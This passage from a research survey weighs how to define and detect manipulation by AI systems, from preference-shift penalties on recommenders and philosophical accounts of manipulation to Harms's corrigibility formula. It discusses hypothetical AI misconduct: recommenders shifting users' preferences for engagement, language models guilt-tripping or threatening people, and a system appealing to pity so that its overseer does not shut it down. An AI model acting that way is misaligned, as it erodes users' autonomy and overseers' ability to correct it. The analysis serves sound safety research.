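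The penalised recommenders were trained to increase the total, so their high totals mainly confirm that the training worked. Plots of users' final preferences are better evidence, and they show that preferences did stay closer to both safe shifts under the penalised long-horizon recommender. Its engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call slight, but that drop leaves it below an ordinary short-sighted recommender. A platform that depends on clicks would therefore do better to use the short-sighted recommender than to adopt the penalty.

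Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers instead trained and judged recommenders inside the learned model, the penalised one scored 15.15 and the unpenalised one 7.17. Their true totals were 15.52 and 3.36. The estimates ranked the two correctly, but the worse recommender's estimate was more than double its true total, so a platform that set a pass mark on estimated scores could easily pass a bad system. Natural shifts were also easy to predict with the learned model, since half its training records came from a recommender that offered the random list 80% of the time. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded, and they say this won't be true of every real platform.

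### One user and several references

Suppose a user's interest in astronomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0 when they join a video platform and 0.8 a year later. A random recommender would have shown them a little astronomy and raised their interest to 0.2. With no recommender, they would have spent the year using their sister's new telescope and reached 0.7. If the value of an astronomy video equals the viewer's interest, the distance per video is 0.8 from the initial state, 0.6 from the random recommender and 0.1 from no recommender. With a tolerance of 0.3, the platform manipulated this user if the reference is the initial state or the random recommender, but not if it is no recommender.

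The user's initial state is the easiest baseline to reject. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that people change without anyone manipulating them and that many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. If we judged influence against the initial state, we would also have to call the sister with the telescope a manipulator.

A random recommender is not entirely neutral, because what it shows depends on what people have uploaded. In the simulation, it moved users' preferences from 130° towards 80°, where the designers had placed a point of attraction. Nothing in the simulation made 80° better for users than 130°.

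The absence of a recommender is hard to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether it means random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. If it means a competitor's recommender that pushes astronomy just as hard, the distance is zero, and two manipulative platforms would each make the other look harmless. They also ask what happens if users would have become more polarised without the system. A recommender that kept those users moderate would be penalised for departing from the natural course.

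If good documentaries produced the user's interest in astronomy, then under the first two references this user is a false positive, of the kind Carroll, Dragan and colleagues knowingly accept. They admit that no list of safe shifts will be complete, but extending the list wouldn't solve the problem. Videos that exploited the user's loneliness could have brought them to the same 0.8, and an entry that counted the shift as safe when documentaries caused it would also count it as safe when those videos did.

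### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues rely less on the comparison with a baseline. They describe manipulation along four axes and use the baseline only in the last.

The first element is the system's incentive to influence the person. Intent also requires that the system's behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective. One sign of intent would be that the system changes its tactics when circumstances change and so keeps influencing the user. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, influence the person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't.

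They take up a definition of harm on which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires both a counterfactual and a judgement about which outcome is better. D contains no such judgement. It records that the astronomy user would have valued the videos less, which could be true even if the user is much better off.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not combine the axes into a definition. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it would count a system as manipulative if it did something covert and harmful once, by accident, while trying out random actions. To partly avoid the dispute about baselines, they suggest asking users how they want to be influenced, for instance how much time they would like to spend on the platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change.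 The later answer is a problem because it comes from a user whom the platform has already changed.

### When the system can change the judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalized this problem in 2024. Reinforcement learning usually uses a Markov decision process, which consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds a set Θ of cognitive states. Each cognitive state θ includes whatever affects how the person evaluates events, such as beliefs and moods, and has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so a single action can change both the outcome and how the person judges it.

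In the main example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores doing nothing at 10 and the theories at −100. One exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, who scores the theories at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If Bob's current preferences determine the score at each step, three exposures earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing three times earns 30, so a system maximizing the total converts him. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so it does nothing. They also prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. If the converted person yields a higher average reward by some fixed margin, conversion becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

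A second example has the same numbers as Bob's but a different story. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She hates the nudges while she is tired but is glad of them once she is energised. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so no objective computed from rewards and transitions can treat them differently. This counts against the whole baseline account, since the distance from inaction is the same in both cases. The rational-agency account at least lets us examine what the conspiracy videos and the nudges do to the person's thinking.

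### Eight objectives, three of them tied to inaction

To train a system in such a model, a designer must decide which of the person's reward functions count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight choices.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores everything the person wanted earlier |
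| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock the person into them |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which are correct |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | Can still lead the person somewhere bad |
| Constrained real-time reward | Present ones, which must develop as they would under inaction | Often allows only inaction |
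| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

A system that maximizes real-time reward can act against a preference that all of a person's selves share. Suppose the ordinary self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the system still influences the person at every step except the last, because the changed self scores both options higher.

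The natural shifts reward blocks the conversion of Bob, since he would reject it under the preferences he would have developed anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues group the 2022 penalty with this reward and the path-specific objective, and the penalty fails on the same two examples, the clickbait and the reluctant poet. In both, the score is based on the preferences the person would have had anyway, although the person who lives with the result has different ones.

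The constrained objective closes that gap by allowing only policies under which preferences develop with the same probabilities as under inaction. It leaves the would-be poet alone, but its optimal policy is inaction in all five examples for which Carroll, Foote and colleagues list optimal policies. In the clickbait example, "inaction" means showing proper news, because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show it by default. They call this choice of default somewhat arbitrary. If the default had been clickbait, the constraint would have forced the system to start with clickbait, because only clickbait produces the disillusionment that would then count as the reader's natural development.

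ParetoUD is their own proposal for permitting some influence without deciding which influence is legitimate. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ, and π₀ is the null policy. From the policies that pass, the designer picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one θ without being worse for another. Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, shows how it can work. Stuck Taylor, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

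Such agreement is rare. Ordinary Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, and tired Diana vetoes the nudges. Every cognitive state the system could bring about also has a veto, even if it never occurs, so a fanatic who would exist only if the system misbehaved can block mild help for the person who exists now.

Yet ParetoUD, though very cautious, allows at least one influence that looks manipulative. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The system can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. A system following ParetoUD would do this, because no version of Charlie rates the result worse than being left alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues mark this case as hard to assess. On the rational-agency account, whether the influence is manipulative depends on whether the anxiety fits the evidence about dehydration, which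 the model doesn't represent.

### Proposals from 2026

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They would allow a system a limited budget of influence, measured against a baseline policy that depends on the context. On a site that teaches astronomy, for example, the baseline could include a growing interest in astronomy, so the system's influence on the user from earlier would use little of the budget. This is more usable than a veto, but someone has to choose a baseline for every context.

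Kanwal and Tran also separate preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, identities and values. The 2022 method infers only the preferences that explain a user's next choice, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't capture long-term preferences. A passing craze for astronomy and a decision to become an astronomer could therefore produce the same measured shift.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants for treating the preferences they currently infer as a fixed target, which overlooks changes in both society and the user. A baseline estimated from old records has the same defect, because the people in those records lived under older norms. Surveying users again would update the baseline, but Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research in which people's reported preferences change with how a question is asked, so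 the survey can change the preferences it is meant to measure.

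## Guilt trips, nagging and flattery: what counts as interfering with reason

The rational-agency account concerns how an influence works on a person's thinking, but it depends on what "bypass" and "subvert" mean, and philosophers have read those words in at least half a dozen ways. The March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation tests these readings with an example. Tonya plans to do one thing, and Irving wants her to do another. He has failed to convince her with reasons and is unwilling to use force or coercion. The entry lists ten other tactics he could use, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, peer pressure and making Tonya doubt her own judgement.

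Suppose Tonya plans to take a job in another city and Irving wants her to stay. He could exaggerate, telling her that rents there are double what they are. He could guilt-trip her by calling the move a betrayal after all he has done for her. He could nag, asking her every day until she gives in. Or he could flatter her with sincere praise so that she wants to please him. A good definition should count all four as manipulation, or at least explain why one of them isn't.

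### Literal bypassing and hidden influence

An influence literally bypasses reason if it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked as people imagine, but according to the encyclopedia it almost certainly doesn't. Conditioning is another candidate. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) retells a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention only when he stepped towards the door.

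None of Irving's ten tactics literally bypasses reason. Tonya hears the accusation of betrayal, thinks about it and makes a decision, even if she does so badly. A definition of manipulation that requires literal bypassing therefore includes hypnosis but excludes all ten tactics.

A weaker reading requires only that the target doesn't notice the influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This explains well why manipulation is bad for reasoning, since people can't scrutinise an influence they haven't noticed. The definition covers the exaggerated rents, because Tonya doesn't know that the figure is false. It also covers gaslighting (making her doubt her judgement so that she relies on his) and the framing effects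 that psychologists study.

But nagging is done openly. Tonya also knows that Irving is trying to make her feel guilty, and the guilt may still influence her. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, finds the same problem in public life. In the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 US election, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. The advertisement is a standard example of political manipulation, yet it appeals openly to fear.

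Some defenders reply that the manipulator hides the intention rather than the influence. This fits Irving if he poses as a neutral adviser on rents, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents know exactly what the teenager wants. The political theorist Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but according to the encyclopedia, nagging may not require even that. Alan Strudler holds that influence is manipulative if it works only because the target is unaware of it, but he doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

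The same flattery can be a hidden influence in one case and not in another. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes someone who goes out of her way to please anyone who flatters her, and a manipulator who praises her constantly but only for things that deserve it. The influence is hidden if she doesn't realise the purpose of the praise, but not if she realises it and still can't resist.

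### Non-rational influence and the central dilemma

The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". On one version of this view, manipulation brings something non-rational into deliberation, whether or not the target notices. That covers guilt trips, flattery and nagging. Tonya's annoyance at the thirtieth request, for example, has no bearing on whether the job is a good one. The false rents fit less well, since Tonya may reason about them normally.

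A problem with this account is that it also covers influences few people would call manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body can change a smoker's mind without conveying any new information. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask others to imagine how an action would feel to the person it affects. A candidate who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes don't really justify.

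Cohen takes the objection further, arguing that if every influence other than argument bypasses reason, then all of language is manipulation. For example, "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a sneer, and the listener tells which from the tone and the situation, not from any argument.

A strict reading of "bypassing" excludes guilt trips and nagging from manipulation, while a loose one includes health warnings and interview clothes. One response is to widen "reason" to include fitting emotions. Fear is a fitting response to lung cancer, so the picture on the cigarette packet would become a kind of rational persuasion. But we would then have to decide whether guilt is a fitting response to leaving Irving behind. According to the encyclopedia, deciding which emotional appeals are manipulative is very close to the question that "bypassing reason" was supposed to answer.

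Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, suggests two ways to defend the looser reading, using the case of a man who wears cologne on a date. The first is that wearing cologne requires no special knowledge of the other person's psychology, but this defence is weak because nagging doesn't either. The second is that people who agree to a date know that such tactics are part of it and can allow for them. This defence is better, and it also works for interviews. It would be harder to apply to AI systems, because people have had only a few years to settle what a chatbot may do, compared with centuries for a suitor.

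### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle's 1996 paper replaces bypassing with the idea that people try to keep their beliefs, desires and emotions up to certain standards, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the matter at hand. Desires should follow what a person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and make the important things stand out.

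The standard of relevance explains how someone can manipulate without lying. Noggle imagines a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, and Hansel sulks. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so the sulking gives her no new belief. It makes her give his wishes more weight than she should when the choice is hers.

This account covers three of the four tactics used on Tonya fairly well. The exaggerated rents give her a false belief. The accusation of betrayal makes her feel more guilt than is warranted. The flattery, if it works as Hansel's sulking does, leads her to give Irving's pleasure too much weight in a decision about her career. The account also gives the right result for the smoking pictures. Noggle asks whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the other person's position for making the decision, and a smoker whose fear matches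 the danger is in a better position than one who feels no fear. This is the best answer to the dilemma so far, because it doesn't depend on whether the influence is an argument.

In Claudia Mills's variant, manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill's variant adds that the resulting faults are typically not in the target's interest. This raises the same problem as the harm criterion, since the friend who uses a guilt trip to keep a woman from returning to an abusive partner is acting in the woman's interest.

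Nagging is a problem for all these versions. Tonya can have true beliefs about the job, a sensible desire to take it and fitting irritation with Irving, and still give in to his nagging. According to the encyclopedia, charm and peer pressure pose similar problems.

Philosophers also disagree about who sets the standard. Noggle and Mills use the influencer's own view of what is false or unfitting, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, treats Noggle's as the most significant account of this type. Others use an objective standard. Suppose Irving honestly believes Tonya owes him her company for life. On Noggle's version he is not manipulating her, because he is trying to make her feel as guilty as he thinks she ought to feel, but on the objective version he is manipulating her without knowing it. Applying Noggle's version to a chatbot would mean finding out what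 the chatbot takes to be true and fitting. The objective version would require deciding how guilty Tonya ought to feel, and Noggle admits there is no procedure for that. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

### Pressure and weakness of will

Philosophers who treat manipulation as pressure can easily classify nagging as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course and isn't forced to take it, but finds it awkward to refuse. On this view, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Nagging, sulking and peer pressure all fit this description. Because cases like the exaggerated rents don't fit it, most philosophers who write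 about pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Cohen objects to the scale itself. A gang member might threaten to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, while a millionaire might amuse himself by offering you a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist than the threat. Yet most people would call the threat coercion and the offer, at worst, manipulation, so the amount of pressure can't be what distinguishes coercion from manipulation.

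A definition of manipulation could simply list trickery and pressure as alternatives. Under Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, for example, a manipulator either deceives or plays on a supposed weakness. This covers nearly everything Irving might try, but it doesn't explain why lying about rents and asking the same question thirty times should both count as manipulation.

In his 2025 book, Noggle proposes that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, an account he discusses again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). On this account, trickery leads people to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Pressure leads them to act against their own judgement of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will.

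Suppose Tonya values the job at 10 and rates the unpleasantness of Irving's nagging until she leaves at 3. By her own reckoning she should go. If she agrees to stay just to end today's conversation, she has acted against her own judgement, and Irving has manipulated her. But if the nagging would go on for years and she rates its unpleasantness at 12, giving in is the better choice and she makes no mistake. The mistake account then implies that the worse nagging isn't manipulation. Noggle could reply that it has become coercion, though that is an odd name for repeated asking.

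One of Cohen's examples raises the same problem without any threat. Your partner wants a family camping trip and you don't. While you are discussing it, your partner asks the children who wants to go camping, and they cheer. You correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. Your partner has manipulated you, even though you have made no mistake and nobody has deceived you.

A defender can answer that the partner changed the situation, not your mind. Noggle's 1996 paper set such cases aside, comparing them to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. His 2021 article distinguishes psychological from situational manipulation using a case from Rudinow. A man turned away by a psychiatric clinic climbs a water tower, and the police who talk him down now believe he is suicidal. The clinic's admitting officer knows better but has no workable choice except to admit him. If situational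 manipulation is a separate phenomenon, the camping trip is not a counterexample to a theory of psychological manipulation. Cohen answers that the two kinds blend into each other and that ordinary speech uses one word for both. Noggle has since argued that a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level to influence customers is using a form of trickery, which makes the distinction harder to maintain.

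Another of Cohen's cases is less convincing. Daphne wants Gabby to choose D, while Gabby is indifferent between A and D. Daphne talks her into B, then C, then D, with decent arguments at each step and without mentioning the plan. Cohen concludes that Daphne manipulated Gabby even though Gabby reasoned well throughout. But someone could reasonably say that Daphne was merely patient, and a judgement this open to dispute shouldn't count for much against a definition.

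### Renzo on falling short of our reasons

Massimo Renzo, in work published in 2025, drops the idea that manipulation avoids reason. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that a manipulator uses the target's capacity to act on reasons to make the target either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

The second possibility matters most when the manipulator is right. Suppose the firm offering Tonya the job is about to collapse. Irving knows this, but she won't listen to him about the firm, so he uses the guilt trip instead. She had reason to stay, but she stays because she feels like a traitor. On Renzo's account, Irving has still manipulated her. The account also covers the exaggerated rents, as well as nagging and flattery whenever they lead Tonya to act on something other than the reasons that should have settled the matter. It handles the camping trip no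 better than the mistake account does, because the children's disappointment is a good reason to go.

The main problem the encyclopedia raises is that "reasons" can mean several things. If Tonya's father is ill, she may have a moral reason to stay and a self-interested reason to leave. A guilt trip about her father would move her towards the moral reason and away from the self-interested one, so whether Irving helps her respond to her reasons or stops her depends on which reasons count. In the case of the failing firm, she has an objective reason to turn the job down, but nothing she knows gives her a reason to do so. Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk look instead at whether the influencer cares about giving good reasons, but they face a related question about which reasons are good.

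Renzo's definition also requires intention, but a guilt trip isn't always intentional. Kate Manne describes a woman who manipulates her relatives into feeling guilty without consciously intending to. The encyclopedia raises the same issue with an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps the ones that bring users back. Some philosophers would say the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, and others would blame a designer who didn't take enough care to prevent this.

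### Whether a definition is possible

The table applies each definition to Irving's four tactics and to the smoking pictures, which a good definition should leave out.

| Manipulation as | False rents | Guilt trip | Nagging | Sincere flattery | Smoking pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypassing | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | No | No | If she doesn't notice its purpose | No |
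| Non-rational influence | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty mental states | Yes | If the guilt is excessive | No | If she gives it too much weight | No |
| Pressure | No | If the guilt works as a penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Inducing a mistake | Yes | If the guilt is excessive | If she acts against her judgement | If she gives it too much weight | No |
| Making her fall short of her reasons | Yes | If it displaces better reasons | If it displaces better reasons | If it displaces better reasons | No |

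The last two rows come closest, but most of their cells include a condition. To apply those conditions, a person must already have a good sense of how much guilt is too much and how much weight a friend's wishes should have.

Cohen thinks this happens with every definition. He points out that someone can deserve to feel guilty and still be manipulated by a person who rubs it in. Societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, over what, in what words and for how long. Anyone judging whether Irving has gone too far relies on those norms, and no definition contains them.

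Felicia Ackerman reached a similar conclusion in 1995. She connects manipulation with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, but argues that no single feature is necessary or sufficient. Cohen develops this into the view that manipulation is a cluster concept, which applies more strongly to a case the more it resembles clear examples. He unites the cluster with the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor fits better the more the influencer acts on the target's mind, exploits weaknesses, hides what is going on, produces unwanted effects and departs from what people expect in the situation.

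This explains why every definition fails and why they fail in different places. Nagging exploits a weakness openly, while the false rents involve a good deal of concealment but need little insight into Tonya. But a cluster concept has no sharp boundary, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to train a machine. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a post about AI motivation, expresses the wish for a notion of manipulation well defined enough to withstand a system that looks for loopholes. Cohen's notion is not that well defined. It also counts a good deal of ordinary tact as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, so a rule against manipulation in his sense would forbid an AI system much of that tact. Cohen accepts that such tact is manipulation, and in *How to Think about the Basic Moral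 Status of Manipulation* he argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation.

Barnhill suggests that people doing applied ethics can identify the feature of an influence that prompted a complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is objectionable, without first settling the definition of manipulation. A designer could then forbid a chatbot to invent facts, or to keep asking after a user refuses, without deciding what the two have in common.

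### From Irving to language models

AI researchers took up these criteria early. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, rewrote the encyclopedia's list with a language model in Irving's place. The human wants to do A and the model wants the human to do B, so the model might flatter, guilt-trip or gaslight the human, or threaten to stop talking to them. Kenton and colleagues went through the bypassing, trickery and pressure accounts, found objections to each, and joined all three with an "or". On their definition a model's communication is manipulative if the human responds to it in a way that benefits the model, and does so because of at least one of the following:

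- the communication has bypassed the human's rational deliberation
- the human has adopted a faulty mental state
- the human faces a cost from the model for not doing what it says

This definition of manipulation requires that the AI system benefit, not that it intend to manipulate. Intention is hard to attribute to an AI system, but researchers can check for a benefit against the objective the system was trained on. This requirement separates manipulation that the objective encourages from mere error. It also brings the definition close to the incentive version of the baseline account, because a chatbot that had picked up guilt trips from its training text, and gained nothing when they worked, would not count as manipulative.

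All four of Irving's tactics can qualify, including nagging. Kenton and colleagues concede that a story that plays on the emotions, a joke that depends on a moment's false belief, or a film with an unexpected twist can qualify too. They suggest that a model might avoid counting as manipulative by making clear that it is providing entertainment, which resembles Todd's point about people on dates knowing the rules. They also accept that the definition covers pictures of the dangers of smoking. For security, they would rather know about every such case and decide afterwards which ones matter. That is sensible for a warning system but much less so for a training penalty, because a model penalised on this definition would learn to avoid emotion and surprise in its stories. The third condition is also too wide because it sets no upper limit on how severe the pressure can be, so it makes no distinction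 between a model that sulks and one that blackmails.

Researchers in 2026 have mostly chosen narrower wording. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) defines manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine informed decisions. This covers the false rents but not nagging, which does none of these things to information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* brings back the word "deliberately", and so the problem of intention that Kenton and colleagues had avoided. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes manipulation as often covert, so guilt trips could count, but it gives no test for which open influences do.

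### What a tester would have to find out

Suppose an overseer is about to shut a system down, the system truthfully mentions that patients depend on it, and the overseer lets it continue. Under the hidden-influence account, a tester has to know whether the overseer noticed the appeal to pity, or easily could have. Under the trickery account, the tester has to know how many patients there are, whether a backup system would look after them, and how much concern their situation warrants. The mistake account also depends on what the overseer thought best when letting the system continue. If the overseer still thought shutdown was right but couldn't face ordering it, the influence worked through weakness of will. Renzo's account requires the tester to know which consideration moved the overseer and whether it was the one that should have, which is roughly the question the overseer was there to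 answer.

Some kinds of interference are easier to detect than others. A tester can check a false claim about rents against the real figures without knowing anything about Tonya. Someone who gave in to nagging can usually say so afterwards. But a person who feels undeserved guilt tends to think it deserved, and a person who has been gaslit no longer trusts the judgement that the tester is asking about. Interviews would therefore find a lot of nagging and miss much of the gaslighting. Kenton and colleagues suggest having the conversation evaluated by a separate human who hasn't been talking to the model. This evaluator wouldn't be subject to the pressure or flattery, but also wouldn't know what Tonya really owes Irving.

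The tester also needs some idea of how well the person normally reasons. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, criticize many philosophical accounts for ignoring how far real people fall short of the rational ideal. Tonya may have been overestimating rents and feeling guilty about Irving long before he said anything. Noggle allows for this in a footnote to the 1996 paper, saying that, strictly speaking, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall further short of the ideal than they already do. To apply this, the tester has to choose a baseline to compare with Tonya's thinking after the influence, either her thinking before it or what she would have thought without it.

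## An adviser who changes its overseer's mind by teaching

Teaching is supposed to change the student's mind, so it is a good test for false positives in an account of manipulation. Suppose an overseer asks an AI system to explain a safety problem in a model that is about to launch, and cancels the launch after reading the explanation. The overseer also asks for a course in moral philosophy, and by the end of it cares far more about animals. In both cases the system told no lies and left out nothing important. Hardly anyone would call either case manipulation, so an account that classifies them that way is wrong.

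### A penalty on changed values

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, has tried to define a corrigible AI system, meaning one that helps the people in charge of it to correct its mistakes and shut it down. A formula he proposed in 2024 scores a policy π by multiplying two quantities:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) )

V is the overseer's values and π₀ is the null policy. Empowerment is the power the overseer has under π minus the power they would have under π₀. The other factor, sim, measures how similar the overseer's probable values are under the two policies. It equals 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Harms suggests exp(−D) as one version, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

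Harms needs sim because his measure of power doesn't depend on the overseer's actual values. A system that maximised empowerment alone would rewrite the overseer's values whenever that made the overseer more powerful.

Suppose that without the system, the overseer would have a 20% chance of coming to care about animals this much, and that the philosophy course raises the chance to 60%. Then D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38, and sim ≈ 0.68. The system does better by teaching the course only if the course empowers the overseer at least about one and a half times as much as a policy that leaves their values alone. A drug that had the same effect on the overseer's values would also get a sim of about 0.68.

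Harms concedes that the measure discourages a system from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. He used it because he knew of nothing better and it works in toy problems. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thinks Harms understates how bad this stopgap is, because even plain facts can change what a person wants.

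In the comments, Harms replied that V covers only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. If a system tells him that the store is closed, he drops his plan to go there, but his values don't change. The system shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the problem.

This reply works for the explanation of the safety problem, since the overseer wanted safe models all along and cancelled the launch because of a new fact. It doesn't work for the philosophy course, which did change what the overseer cares about. It also depends on being able to tell a change of plan from a change of values, and many people couldn't say which had happened to them. The same story can change only a listener's plans, by teaching someone who already cares about all suffering that pigs suffer,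 or it can change a listener's values, by making someone who already knew that pigs suffer start to mind.

### Protecting the overseer from other people

A commenter on Harms's proposal raised a different objection, that the penalty would also stop the system from defending people against manipulation by others, perhaps even when they ask for help. This is because the system has to keep their values close to what they would have been without it.

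Suppose a propaganda campaign has a 70% chance of making the overseer value loyalty to a party leader above everything else. The system explains how the campaign works, and the probability falls to 20%. The divergence is about 0.53 and sim is about 0.59, so the system's penalty is larger than for the philosophy course. If the system doesn't intervene, the probability stays at 70% and sim is 1.

Harms agreed, and added that the system couldn't even let the overseer use a general-purpose tool to keep manipulators out. In the extreme, it might itself manipulate the overseer on behalf of the people who would otherwise have done so. He had already noticed a related problem over longer periods. If a system did nothing, its overseer would presumably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have brainwashed the overseer, the formula gives the actual system a reason to reproduce the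 brainwashing.

### Comparing one minute at a time

Harms fixes this by making the comparison over a shorter time. He imagines a system that tosses a quantum coin every minute and, with a chance of 1 in 10³⁰, does nothing for that minute. The baseline is then what the overseer would value if the system had just frozen, which is roughly what they value already. A system judged this way could build a defence against the propaganda on request. The overseer's values might end up far from where the campaign would have taken them, but no single minute of the system's work would change them much.

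The same arithmetic permits a great deal of influence if it comes in small steps. Suppose the system raises the overseer's chance of caring about animals from 20% to 60% in forty steps of one percentage point, each within its own minute. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so the forty divergences add up to only about 0.009, compared with 0.38 for a single jump. The baseline also moves with the overseer, since by the tenth step it includes the effects of the first nine. Under a linear measure such as total variation, the steps would still add up to 0.4 however finely the system divided the change, but a comparison confined to the present minute doesn't add them up.

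Delayed effects are even easier to miss. If the system gives the overseer a book on Monday and the book changes the overseer's mind on Thursday, the comparison made on Monday shows no effect.

So the repair allows a slow philosophy course, but it also allows slow propaganda, and it still penalizes a single honest argument that changes someone's mind in under a minute. Speed isn't a good guide to whether influence is legitimate, because some of the best-known arguments in ethics take only a few sentences and indoctrination often takes years.

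The overseer's main protection is the agent's short horizon. An agent that cares only about the present minute gains nothing by planning a change that takes a year. This protection is closer to the incentive version than to the effect version, and it has the incentive version's weakness. Krueger and colleagues trained recommenders that learned only to predict the next click, but selection among them still favoured those whose users drifted. Harms also considered adding a milder penalty for manipulating the overseer's past and future selves, which would catch more of the slow influence but bring back some of the trouble with teaching.

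Another commenter suggested that each instruction should allow the system an ordinary amount of influence. A system asked to teach philosophy could change the student about as much as the usual teaching methods do, and if it expected to cause much more or much less change, it would ask first. This resembles the budget that Kanwal and Tran proposed for preferences, and it handles the philosophy course better than the null policy does. Harms thought the idea promising but worried about how a system would use its allowance. If a propagandist offered resources to any AI that implanted certain values in its users, a system allowed to influence a student by teaching philosophy could use up that allowance implanting those values in exchange for the resources.

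### The mistake in the measure of power

The other factor in Harms's formula turned out to have a worse fault. He illustrates his measure of power with a queen, Alice, who orders her own meals. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and she orders her favourite 90% of the time. Her power is the expected value, by her own tastes, of the meal that follows her order, minus the expected value of the meal that would follow an order based on random tastes. It is about 31 if her servants bring the right dish 70% of the time, and about 57 if they always do. If they ignore her orders and read her face to serve her favourite, her meals are better than in either of those cases, but her power is zero.

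Harms later found that a system could score well on this measure by ruining nearly everything. The formula adds a term in which Alice's order doesn't match the tastes that show in her face, and subtracts a term in which it does. Servants who could compare her order with her face would therefore score best by obeying her when the two differ and serving something vile when they match. In real life the two nearly always match, so Alice would nearly always get the vile dish. Harms has since discarded the formula except as a cautionary tale, and now advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of a term that represents human values.

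The 2022 recommender penalty contains a similar minus sign. If its two weights summed to more than 1, users' actual preferences would count negatively, and the system would score higher when people disliked what they picked. The researchers used weights whose sum was well below 1.

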